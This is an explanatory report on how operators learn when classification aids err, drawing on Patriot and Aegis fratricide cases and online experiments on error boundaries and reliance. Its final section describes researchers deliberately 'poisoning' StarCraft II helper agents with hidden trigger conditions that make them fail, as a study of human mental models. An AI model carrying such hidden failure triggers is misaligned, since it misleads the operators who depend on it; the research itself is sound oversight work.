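# What Operators Can Learn About the Errors of Rule-Based and Neural-Network Classification Aids

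## Classification aids, mental models and calibrated reliance

A classification aid assigns a contact, such as a radar track or a camera image, to a class and shows the result to an operator, who decides what to do about it. The standard example is air defense, where a radar system follows a moving object and records its speed, height and heading as a track. The track may also show whether the object answered an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. The aid uses the track to propose a class, such as "friendly aircraft" or "missile". The operator can accept the class, override it, or check it against something else, such as a flight plan or a call to a neighboring unit. Some of the proposals are wrong, and the operator has to work out which ones.

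*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes this operator as the supervisor of an automated process. In one arrangement, the computer suggests an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. In another, the computer goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. Not responding then counts as acceptance, so an operator who is busy with a second track can accept the advice on the first without looking at it. Hawley and colleagues link friendly-fire engagements by the Patriot missile system in the two Gulf wars to misclassified tracks.

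In a rule-based aid, people write the conditions. An invented rule might call a track a missile if it moves faster than 700 meters per second, descends steeply and does not answer IFF. An instructor can teach that rule in a minute, and the operator can then work out what the aid will propose for any track on the screen. To build a learned classifier, engineers run a training procedure that adjusts the internal numbers of a program, here usually a neural network, until its outputs closely match the labels in a large set of examples. The result may be more accurate than any rule, but nobody wrote down why one track falls into one class and its neighbor into another, and operators can't read the numbers as conditions. They have to learn about the aid's errors some other way, and it is far from obvious which ways work.

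### Knowing how it works and knowing when it errs

An operator's beliefs about an aid are called a mental model. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, define the term as a person's internal representation of a system, built through use and from prior knowledge, that helps them predict what the system will do. Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they interview people, have them think aloud, ask them to predict outputs or get them to draw the system. Each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which has the same lead author, reviewed 88 studies and found the concept fragmented, so two studies of "mental models" may well have measured different things.

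An old distinction separates structural models, which cover how a system works inside, from functional models, which cover how it behaves and how to use it. Human-factors writers have often hoped that giving operators a structural model would also give them a functional one. For instance, Hawley and colleagues repeat advice from 1980 that operators trust an automated component better when they understand its logic, and that designers should make it do the task roughly as the operator would.

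A recent experiment gives some reason for doubt. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools write a cover letter with an assistant that suggested next sentences, some with planted spelling and grammar mistakes. Half first watched a video on how to use the assistant, and half watched a longer one that also explained how it produced its suggestions. This second group did better on questions about the assistant's inner workings, but their finished letters contained more errors per word. In an exploratory analysis, they had also accepted more flawed suggestions per word.

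This was a small study of letter writing, a very different task from operating a radar console. The extra knowledge also could not have helped much, because the researchers inserted the mistakes at a fixed frequency. An account of how the assistant worked therefore gave no clue to which suggestion would be bad. Still, the study illustrates that a person can understand how a system works without knowing when it will fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) treats "How does the system work?" and "When does the system err?" as separate questions, and an operator with a track on the screen has to answer the second.

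### The decision boundary and the error boundary

If every possible track is a point on a map, one line separates the real missiles from the real aircraft. A second line, the aid's decision boundary, separates the tracks that the aid classifies as missiles from those it classifies as aircraft. The aid misclassifies the tracks that lie between the two lines. The error boundary separates these tracks from the ones that the aid classifies correctly.

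Someone who has memorized the invented rule above knows the decision boundary perfectly, but they also need to know something about the world to know the error boundary, for example that a friendly jet with a dead transponder sometimes dives that fast. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) reach the same conclusion formally in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. Most explanations of a model derive from its decision boundary, and they cannot improve a person's grasp of its errors unless the person brings some knowledge of the task. Experimenters can test participants' grasp of the decision boundary by asking them to guess what the model will output, and their grasp of the errors by asking whether they agree with an output they have seen, but good results on the first test do not imply good results on the second.

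Bansal and colleagues supply a compact notation. Write x for the input and h(x) for the aid's output. The true error boundary is a function f that gives, for each input and output, whether the output is correct:

f : (x, h(x)) → {T, F}

The person carries around an approximation of f, the mental model m:

m : x′ → {T, F}

The prime on x′ marks the features that the person can see, which may differ from the features that the aid uses. Bansal and colleagues call this gap representation mismatch. In their example, a doctor knows whether a patient takes the prescribed pills, which the electronic record omits, while the software has trends in the patient's measurements. In air defense, a network might use fine detail in the radar return that the screen never shows, and the operator might know that a friendly patrol is due back at six.

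Two tracks can therefore look identical to the operator even though the aid is right about one and wrong about the other, so no m that predicts only "right" or "wrong" can match f. At best, the operator can know the probability that the aid is correct on tracks that look alike. Bansal and colleagues allow for this probabilistic kind of m, which may also use the aid's output and its stated confidence.

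Even a perfect m does not always tell the operator the right class. If there are only two classes, knowing that the aid is wrong reveals the right one. But if the classes are aircraft, missile and drone, an operator who is sure that "missile" is wrong still has to work out whether the object is an aircraft or a drone.

### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Calibrated reliance, which much of the literature calls "appropriate reliance", means accepting the aid's advice when it is likely enough to be right and rejecting it otherwise. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Experimenters can count instances of over-reliance. One cause is automation bias, in which people who rely on automated decisions pay less attention to information that contradicts them.

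To do the counting, most experimenters make each participant decide twice, once alone and once after seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four outcomes that are informative:

| First judgment | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct reliance on the aid |
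| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Under-reliance |

The stricter count of reliance leaves out cases in which the person and the aid agreed from the start, because the person may have either followed the advice or ignored it. An older count includes these cases and treats every final decision that matches a wrong recommendation as over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten used the older count and ten used the stricter one, so figures for over-reliance from different papers are often not comparable.

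A made-up example shows how far the measures can diverge. An operator judges 100 tracks, each either an aircraft or a missile. The operator and the aid agree on 70 tracks and are both right on 66 of those. They disagree on the other 30, where the aid is right on 20 and the operator on 10. After seeing the advice, the operator switches to the aid's answer on 15 of the 20 tracks where the aid is right and on 6 of the 10 where it is wrong.

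On the stricter count, this operator took correct advice in 75% of the cases where it was needed (15 of 20) and resisted wrong advice in 40% (4 of 10). On the older count, the operator followed 10 of the aid's 14 wrong recommendations. The operator's final accuracy was 85%. A second operator who accepted every recommendation without looking, and so could not have caught any errors, would have scored 86%, the same as the aid alone. Accuracy therefore barely distinguishes the second operator from the first, who caught four errors.

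The example also shows a puzzle that Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in published experiments, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. When a team scores below the aid alone, it seems that the person should rely on the aid more, yet the counts show people accepting too much wrong advice. They resolve this by separating how often a person follows the aid from the choice of cases in which to follow it. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the aid, here 21 of 30. They then compare the person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

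If the information was enough to tell the 20 cases from the 10, which is a generous assumption, the ideal score is 96. An ideal decision-maker who had to switch exactly 21 times would score 95. The operator therefore lost one track by switching slightly too often and ten by switching on the wrong tracks. Guo and colleagues call the first part reliance loss and the second discrimination loss. Telling this operator to trust the aid more, or to trust it less, would recover almost none of the loss.

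Reported trust is an even less direct measure of the target. Raees and Papangelis stress that trust is an attitude, while reliance is behavior. An operator may follow an aid they distrust because there is no time to do anything else, or rate an aid highly mainly because it tends to agree with them. Satisfaction ratings have the same weakness. In the cover-letter experiment, the group that left more errors in its letters also rated the assistant easier to use, although the difference in ratings was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

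This literature also calls for care because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices, on tasks such as judging hotel reviews or identifying birds, and none of the tasks the review lists is military. In addition, 13 of the studies measured over-reliance but only 8 measured under-reliance, which is a problem for air defense, where rejecting a correct missile warning can be as deadly as accepting a false one.

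### When to accept

How likely is "likely enough"? Suppose that accepting correct advice gains G, accepting wrong advice costs L, and checking the track is worth zero. Let p be the probability that the advice on this track is right. Accepting is then worth, on average,

pG − (1 − p)L

and it beats checking when this is greater than zero. Rearranging gives the acceptance rule:

accept when p > L / (G + L)

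In the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, online workers gained 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice and got nothing for having the computer work out the answer. Accepting advice therefore raised a worker's expected earnings only if the advice was more than 80% likely to be right (16 / (4 + 16) = 0.8). A worker who thought it 75% likely to be right should still have declined it.

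On a real console, a check takes time and can give the wrong answer. The threshold drops if checks are slow or unreliable. G and L also depend on the class the aid proposes. Wrongly accepting "missile" may kill a friendly crew, and wrongly accepting "friendly aircraft" may let a missile through, so an operator can reasonably demand different levels of certainty for the two proposals.

The p in the rule is the probability that the aid is right about the track in question, or at least about tracks of its kind. Average accuracy is a poor substitute. Suppose an aid is right on 900 of 1,000 tracks, with the same payoffs in cents. An operator who knows only that the aid is 90% accurate accepts everything, because 0.9 exceeds 0.8, and earns 2,000 cents. Now suppose the aid is right on 96% of 900 ordinary tracks but on only 36% of the other 100, which are of some recognizable kind. An operator who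 knows this accepts the ordinary tracks, checks the rest and earns 2,880 cents, which is 880 more from the same aid.

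## How written rules produce error conditions that can be stated

A rule-based aid compares each measured feature of a track with a written condition, picks the class that fits the results and shows the operator the symbol for that class. Anyone who knows the conditions can therefore work out before takeoff which friendly aircraft the aid will misclassify.

### An invented rule and its 40 errors

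Consider an invented aid that protects a battery, meaning a group of missile launchers with its radar and control station. The aid classifies a track as a missile if four conditions hold, and as an aircraft otherwise. Here is the rule applied to a friendly jet that is coming in to land with a dead transponder:

| Feature | Measurement | Condition for "missile" | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 230 meters per second | Above 200 | Yes |
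| Descent | 40 meters per second | Above 20 | Yes |
| Heading | 4 degrees off the battery | Within 10 degrees | Yes |
| IFF | No reply | No reply | Yes |

The screen shows a missile symbol for the jet. It would show the same symbol for a track at 900 meters per second, so the operator can't tell from it that the jet only just met the speed condition.

The error condition follows from the rule. The aid answers "missile" only when a track meets all four conditions, so it misclassifies a friendly aircraft exactly when that aircraft meets all four:

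friendly ∧ fast ∧ descending ∧ heading for the battery ∧ no IFF reply → wrongly classified as a missile

The aid also wrongly gives a missile the symbol for an aircraft if the missile fails any one of the conditions, for instance because it flies level.

Suppose that 1,000 friendly aircraft pass in a month. The runway lies behind the battery, so 200 of them come in fast, descending and heading toward the battery, and 40 of those 200 do not answer IFF. The aid misclassifies these 40 as missiles and classifies the other 960 correctly. If 10 real missiles arrive in the same month and all meet the conditions, the aid is right on 970 of 1,010 tracks, or 96%. But it shows the missile symbol 50 times, and only 10 of those tracks, or 20%, are missiles.

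An operator who knows the rule still cannot tell which 10 of the 50 are missiles. All 50 meet the rule's four conditions, so checking the speed and heading again adds nothing. The operator needs a fact that the rule does not use. Suppose that 36 of the 40 misclassified jets are on the published approach path to the runway, along with 1 of the 10 missiles. A missile symbol on the path is then right 1 time in 37, and a missile symbol anywhere else is right 9 times in 13. Knowing the rule helps the operator see that landing jets with silent transponders are the friendly aircraft at risk, and therefore which facts are worth checking.

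An operator with twenty seconds to spare can also test the classification by waiting to see whether the track turns. When the jet turns to line up with the runway, it stops heading for the battery, so the third condition fails and the symbol changes to an aircraft. A missile aimed at the battery keeps coming, so waiting is dangerous if the track really is a missile.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

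On March 22, 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down ZG710, a Royal Air Force Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of a British Board of Inquiry in enough detail to follow the error step by step.

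The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq at the published speed and height, and the pilot had just begun to descend toward the base at Ali Al Salem. Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them.

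The jet did not answer IFF either. The Board concluded that the jet's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the classification. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered in Mode 1 either.

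The crew therefore saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The Board estimated that they had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed.

Anyone with the criteria could have stated before the war that a Patriot battery might classify a friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile if the aircraft descended toward it without answering IFF. The crew had completed their training but had not learned to recognize this case. The training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had focused on generic threats, not on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. The Board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

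Whether better training would have saved the jet depends partly on how long the crew had to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than 10 seconds, which would have left the crew little choice but to fire or risk holding fire. Even a minute may not have been enough to consult headquarters. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so a neighboring battery relayed its messages to headquarters by radio. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, judges that this relay was probably too slow to identify the track.

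The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter, based on the known threat from Iraq. Tightening a condition usually makes an aid miss some real missiles. Suppose that a higher speed limit in the invented rule stopped the aid from classifying 32 of the 40 jets as missiles, but also made it classify 1 of the 10 missiles as an aircraft. The aid would then make 9 errors instead of 40, but one of the 9 could destroy the battery. Over Kuwait, tighter criteria would probably have missed few missiles, because many of the missiles that the broad criteria covered were not part of the known threat. McCarthy adds that the crew could have entered narrower criteria by hand if headquarters had told them to.

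The traffic over Iraq and Kuwait also made broad criteria risky. Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days of operations, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to a Pentagon advisory panel whose findings McCarthy summarizes. The panel estimated that the more than 60 Patriot units in the area could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even an improbable combination of faults was likely to occur.

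### The loss of the F/A-18

Later in the same campaign, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Knowing the classification rule would not have revealed the problem. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the loss to a false track and a misunderstanding about the launchers.

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. Units kept Patriot in automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it, but put their launchers on standby so that it could not shoot. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order had the same effect as an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic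 missile to detect, the interceptor's seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead.

An operator who knew the classification rule perfectly would still have agreed with the screen, because the fault was in the measurements. A description of friendly aircraft that look like missiles doesn't cover a track with no object behind it. The launcher problem can be stated as an if-then rule: if the mode is automatic, the class is ballistic missile and a launcher is ready, then fire. But that rule is part of the firing logic, so someone could know every condition for classifying tracks and still not know it. Hawley writes that the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or did not remember, in the heat of the moment, what readying the launchers would do.

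Hawley's accounts of this case do not quite agree. The 2007 report and Hawley's 2011 article in Armed Forces Journal, *Not by widgets alone*, both say the system misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. If it did, there was an error condition about aircraft that the crew could have learned. The 2017 account is more believable because it explains the mechanism in much more detail, but it is a personal recollection written 14 years after the event.

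### What Patriot crews knew about its errors

Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, calls its engagement algorithms "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Written rules give a definite answer for every track, even for kinds of track that the rule writers never considered. Operators have to deal with the unusual or ambiguous cases, and they can do so only if they know which ones those are.

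A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that this information never reached operator training or procedures. The Army assumed that crews would compensate for the errors, and its testers never checked whether they could. Users continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles, and its apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 encouraged this belief. In the notation of Bansal and colleagues, the crews' mental model m returned "true" for every track.

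US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed the Tornado and the F/A-18. Hawley puts much of the blame on decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, since the crews had done what the Army taught them. The Army's board of inquiry criticized the training for emphasizing "rote drills" over judgment. A crew could do very well in such drills without ever seeing a track that the aid had misclassified.

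In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) proposed what amounts to teaching the error boundary. They recommended that testers push the system until it fails and find out why. The Army should then, in their view, tell commanders and operators about the patterns of failure and train crews in those situations, so that operators could trust the system in some contexts and doubt it in others. They were not sure this would work, and wrote that even well-prepared operators might be unable to make the necessary decisions.

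The Army adopted part of this. Hawley considers the most important change to be the acceptance that the system is not always right. Crews now train on incidents like those of 2003, and instructors teach them how to query the system to check a classification. Patriot also gained a Weapon Safe feature, which requires operators' explicit consent before the system engages a track. It replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby, which had caught out the tactical director.

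As of 2017, the Army had not substantially lengthened Patriot training. In 2006, a US officer could qualify to control Patriot engagements after about eight months, while an Israeli officer needed at least 31 months of training and unit experience. Hawley's team ran a demonstration course built around repeated practice with expert feedback. It had good results but little follow-up, according to the Armed Forces Journal article. In tests of later software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

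One reason may be that crews can learn the example without learning the error condition. Hawley and Mares (2007) warn in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* against simply inserting the 2003 incidents into exercises, because those incidents represent a wider class of surprises. They also estimate that a training scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because the trainees recognize it. A crew that has seen the Tornado scenario four times may hold fire because it remembers the exercise, and then shoot at a different aircraft with the same fault.

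This evidence comes mainly from Hawley and close colleagues, who worked from documents, interviews and observation. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode since the early 1990s and was hardly neutral. None of this work compared crews who had practiced on misclassified tracks with crews who had not, so it gives good reasons to teach error conditions but does not measure how much the teaching helps.

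### Aegis doctrine and the Vincennes

Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defense system, uses written if-then rules called "doctrines", which its crew can activate separately or together. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes several of them. Under identification doctrine, Aegis labels a track as friend, unknown or hostile according to its location, speed, course and reply to an IFF (identification friend or foe) query. IFF doctrine sends that query automatically within a certain area. Drop-track doctrine removes tracks that meet preset criteria for false ones, such as clutter from the weather.

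A crew that activates a doctrine also accepts the condition under which that doctrine errs. Drop-track doctrine, for instance, removes a real object from the display if it meets the criteria for clutter, which leaves the operator no symbol to question. An operator who knows that the doctrine is active at least knows that a real object may be present where the display shows nothing.

Patriot has similar manual and automatic modes, and Kahn and colleagues attribute the main difference to the two services. The Navy has preferred to have people make decisions, and several qualified sailors help identify a track. A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that IFF equipment might well malfunction and advised them to send as many aircraft as possible to a contact that did not reply. If time was short, however, they were to assume that the contact was an enemy. A sailor who followed this advice in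 a hurry would have made the error despite knowing the condition that caused it.

Skepticism toward the aid can also be dangerous. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew instead reported a descending military aircraft. The American Homefront Project (2025) reported that the sailors at the display thought it was an F-14 fighter on an attack run. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had suggested an assault that weekend.

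Judged by its outcome, this was under-reliance, since the aid was right and the crew acted on a different answer. It is less clear that anyone considered the identification and rejected it. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew did not seem to recognize the information at all. In either case, a list of the conditions under which Aegis errs would have been little use, because it would not have included this track. The crew needed to notice the system's identification and know that Aegis could identify a climbing airliner correctly.

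### What knowledge of the rule requires

Crews can use a rule to anticipate errors only if they know the rule or its consequences. Armies have a reason to keep the exact conditions secret, because an enemy who knows them can try to build a missile that fails one. But operators don't need the exact thresholds. A warning that "landing jets with dead transponders can look like missiles" would have described the Tornado, and it reveals much less to an enemy.

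The inputs also have to be sound, or the crew has to know which ones are faulty. Suppose the battery has no valid IFF codes in the invented month, so none of the 200 jets heading for it can give a reply the aid accepts. The rule is the same, but the missile symbol now appears 210 times and is correct 10 times. The probability that it is correct drops from 20% to under 5%. An operator who knows the rule but not about the missing codes will think the symbol is about four times as likely to be correct as it is.

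The number of conditions matters too, but less than how they combine. Four yes-or-no conditions allow 16 combinations, and 20 allow more than a million. A list of 20 is still manageable if a missile simply has to meet all of them. It becomes much harder to use when the effect of one condition depends on another, as the effect of readying a launcher depended on Patriot's mode. Four conditions form 6 pairs that could interact this way, and 20 form 190.

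Crews also need practice on tracks that meet the error condition, with enough variety that they cannot simply recognize the exercise. The practice must include real missiles among the false alarms, because a crew that trained only on misclassified jets could learn to dismiss every missile symbol. In the hypothetical month, a crew that did this would be right 40 times and let 10 missiles through.

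## What makes an error condition learnable

A learned classifier has no written rule to consult, so its operators or their instructors have to watch it succeed and fail and work out what the failures have in common. This is much easier for some failures than for others. A crew may notice within days that an aid misclassifies every low, slow contact, but they may never notice the pattern if it usually but not always misclassifies two unrelated kinds of track.

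Bansal and colleagues expected that how easily a person can learn an error condition would depend on how short the condition is, how cleanly it separates errors from correct answers, and how many features the person has to search through. They tested all three factors in an online game.

### Parsimony, stochasticity and dimensionality

Bansal and colleagues call a short error condition parsimonious. Here is an invented one for an air-defense aid, where ∧ means "and":

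descending ∧ no IFF reply → the aid errs

A less parsimonious condition adds an alternative, where ∨ means "or":

(descending ∧ no IFF reply) ∨ (level ∧ over the sea) → the aid errs

In logic, a single requirement such as "descending" is a literal, and a group of literals joined by "and" is a conjunction. The short condition has one conjunction of two literals, and the long condition has two such conjunctions. An operator who has learned only the first half of the long condition will keep seeing errors over the sea with no apparent cause.

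Stochasticity is the degree to which a condition fails to separate errors from correct answers. Write E for the condition. If it separates them perfectly, then

P(error | E) = 1 and P(error | not E) = 0

An aid's errors may match a condition E exactly, so that the aid errs on every track that meets E and on no others. If the aid instead errs on 85% of the tracks that meet E and on no others, its errors are one-sided. E no longer guarantees an error, but every error is still a clue to E because it occurs on a track that meets E. If the aid also errs on 15% of the tracks that do not meet E, its errors are two-sided, and some of them lead the operator toward the wrong condition.

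Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why real errors are stochastic. Training may leave a few awkward cases misclassified to keep the model simple. A mismatch between the model's representation of a case and the person's can hide what sets the errors apart. The outcome may also be partly random or depend on something nobody measured.

Dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case. Each extra feature adds possible error conditions for the operator to consider. If each feature has two values, such as "descending" and "not descending", then three features allow 12 conjunctions of two literals, and six features allow 60. For conditions made of two such conjunctions, the count rises from 66 to 1,770. An operator can't test 1,770 hypotheses, so they have to guess which features are worth watching.

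### The assembly-line game

In the game, box-like objects of different shapes, colors and sizes pass along an assembly line, and the player labels each one as defective or not. An aid named Marvin recommends a label. The player either accepts it or clicks "Compute", which always produces the right label. The researchers generated the true labels at random, so players could not learn to recognize a defective object, and the only useful thing they could learn was when Marvin erred.

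Accepting gained 4 cents or lost 16 and Compute paid nothing, hence the acceptance threshold of 80%. In a companion study with the same game, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, initially made Marvin right exactly 80% of the time. A player who accepted everything would then average nothing:

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0

A player who knew a clean error condition could accept Marvin's answers on the 80% of objects where they were right and use Compute on the rest. This strategy would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object, all of it from knowing where the errors were.

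The researchers hired 25 workers for each experimental condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, at an average of $20 an hour. To exclude people who clicked at random, they dropped the lowest-performing quarter of workers, leaving about 19 per condition. This probably also removed some workers who tried and failed to learn the error condition, so the results likely make learning look easier than it was.

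On average, these workers got closer to the best possible score as the game went on, but one worker's record shows how uneven the learning could be. Objects had three visible features, and Marvin erred on every small circle, whatever its color. The worker accepted wrong advice on a small red circle, lost 16 cents, and began to override Marvin on small red circles. The worker then lost money on several small blue circles before overriding Marvin on those too, and later got another small red circle wrong. Only after that mistake, the worker began to ignore color and override Marvin on all small circles. Most of the wrong decisions came before about round 45.

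For a while, this worker seems to have held a correct but needlessly long condition:

(small ∧ circle ∧ red) ∨ (small ∧ circle ∧ blue) → Marvin errs

If every object is red or blue, this condition is the same as "small ∧ circle". The long version gives a person more to remember, which may be why the worker made one more mistake before finding the short one.

Bansal and colleagues call the belief that Marvin fails only on small red circles over-fitted, because it leaves out some of the errors. An over-generalized belief, such as "Marvin fails on all small shapes", includes objects that Marvin gets right. In the game, over-fitting leads to over-reliance, which costs 16 cents each time, and over-generalizing leads to under-reliance, which forgoes 4 cents. A worker who had just lost money on a small red circle would therefore have done well to distrust too many objects at first and narrow the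 belief later. The same advice isn't reliable for an air-defense crew, because distrusting a correct missile warning may do far more harm than a needless check.

Narrowing a belief also requires evidence that the aid is right. Compute paid zero whether or not Marvin's recommendation was correct, so workers who looked only at the payoffs would learn nothing about Marvin from objects where they used Compute. Operators who always override the aid on a certain kind of track are in a similar position unless someone tells them afterwards what the object was.

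### Results for the three properties

Workers scored higher when the error condition had one conjunction than when it had two. The researchers gave different workers equivalent formulas, for instance "red and square" to one and "blue and circle" to another, so the result does not depend on red squares being easier to notice.

The number of literals had a more puzzling effect. When the researchers kept to one conjunction and a fixed number of visible features, scores went up as they added literals, even though a condition with more literals takes longer to write and so, by the definition of parsimony, should be harder to learn. They attribute the increase to the errors becoming more specific. The companion study cites earlier results from the same team that seem to show the opposite, that workers more easily form a mental model of conditions with fewer literals.

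Both could be true, because the score depends on how often the errors come up as well as on learning. A worker may take a long time to discover that errors occur only on small blue squares with stripes, but lose little in the meantime if such objects are rare. For an operator, a narrow error condition like this becomes a serious problem when the cases it covers are rare in training but common in a war.

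Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose. Bansal and colleagues recommend dropping features that neither the aid nor the person needs, and weighing how much each remaining feature improves the aid's accuracy against how much it harms people's mental models. That advice is hard to apply in air defense, because a crowded screen makes the aid's errors harder to learn, but the approach path to a runway may be the only information that shows an operator that a missile symbol is false.

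The researchers tested stochasticity in four settings. The third column below applies the game's payoffs to objects that do not meet the error condition:

| Error rate when the condition holds | Error rate otherwise | Average gain from accepting otherwise | Workers' choices over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved toward 100% best choices |
| 85% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved toward 100% best choices |
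| 70% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved toward 100% best choices |
| 85% | 15% | 1 cent | Stayed close to 50% |

Workers coped with one-sided errors, although more slowly as the condition became less reliable. They mostly failed to cope with two-sided errors. Under the acceptance rule, the best policy in all four settings is to use Compute when the condition holds and accept the advice otherwise. In the two-sided setting, advice was 85% likely to be right when the condition did not hold, just above the 80% threshold for accepting it. But a worker who followed the best policy still lost 16 cents on about one acceptance in seven, and each loss looked like evidence against the policy.

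Workers also had less to gain from learning the condition in the last, two-sided setting. A worker who gave up and clicked Compute on everything would lose an average of 4 cents on each object outside the condition in the first three settings, but only 1 cent in the two-sided one. Some workers may have failed to find the condition and others may have had little reason to keep looking, but the experiment does not separate these explanations.

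People can miss a difference in an aid's accuracy between two kinds of case, even when only one feature separates them. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), users judged whether videos showed stalled or flowing blood vessels, with help from an AI assistant. One version of the assistant was better at recognizing stalled vessels, another was better at recognizing flowing ones, and a third was balanced. Afterward, 72% of users disagreed or were unsure that they knew what types of errors it made. Asked which kind of vessel it got wrong more often, most users in each of the three groups thought it erred equally often on both. Of the 33 people who answered this question after using one of the unbalanced versions, only 9 named the kind on which it did worse.

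Researchers have followed up on the game less than one might expect. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper for the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that little earlier research compared different patterns of AI errors. Much of the evidence therefore still comes from one game played by online workers.

### What the game leaves out

The game's biggest omission, a deliberate one, is that participants could not judge the object themselves. The game therefore does not measure how an operator's own knowledge helps or harms. A Patriot operator who knows where friendly jets land may doubt a missile symbol without having learned anything about the aid. Such knowledge can make up for a poor mental model, but an operator who is confident that a track looks friendly may also reject a correct warning.

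Compute also gave the correct answer instantly, and workers got feedback after every decision. An air-defense crew's checks take time and may give the wrong answer, and the crew may not learn what a track was until weeks later, if at all. The worker in the example needed dozens of rounds with immediate feedback to learn a condition with two literals. The 2003 campaign had only 11 Patriot engagements, so a crew could hardly have learned its aid's error condition from combat alone.

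Finally, the researchers wrote the error conditions themselves, using features that workers could see and name, so a short formula always described when errors occurred, at least most of the time. The errors of a real neural network may follow no such formula.

### Planted failures in StarCraft II

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which participants could do the task themselves. They played StarCraft II, a fast strategy game in which players command armies. They defended a base with squads of marines and could hand control of a squad to a helper agent, a neural network trained by trial and error. Participants had 50 to 100 hours of experience with the game but were not military operators.

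The researchers "poisoned" the helpers with hidden failure rules. When certain conditions held, the helper stopped attacking and simply walked toward the enemy. One of the rules was:

enemy in the bottom left quadrant ∧ odd number of marines → the helper fails

Few players would think to check whether they had an odd number of marines, yet this condition is easy by the standards of Bansal and colleagues. It has two literals and one conjunction, like "small ∧ circle", and as described it is perfectly clean. Counting literals does not measure how likely a person is to consider each one. The assembly-line game mostly avoided this problem by using shapes, colors and sizes.

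Participants often started with wrong beliefs and kept them. The helper failed in about a third of the waves of enemies, and some players over-generalized so far that they decided the "AI is terrible" and were reluctant to use it at all. Many gave it human motives, such as being scared of big enemies. One player thought it had an elaborate plan to go after the biggest enemy, although simple behavior such as attacking the nearest enemy could give the same impression. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail that way.

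The explanations came from a second model, which predicted the helper's actions from variables that players could understand. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming* describes the method. The researchers computed these variables, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen, from low-level data, such as a map of enemy positions. They trained the second model on several hundred episodes, and it was over 99% accurate on episodes held back for testing. The software then looked for changes to the variables that would have changed the action. A player reviewing a recorded game might read that the helper would have moved elsewhere if there had been more than two enemies in the top half.

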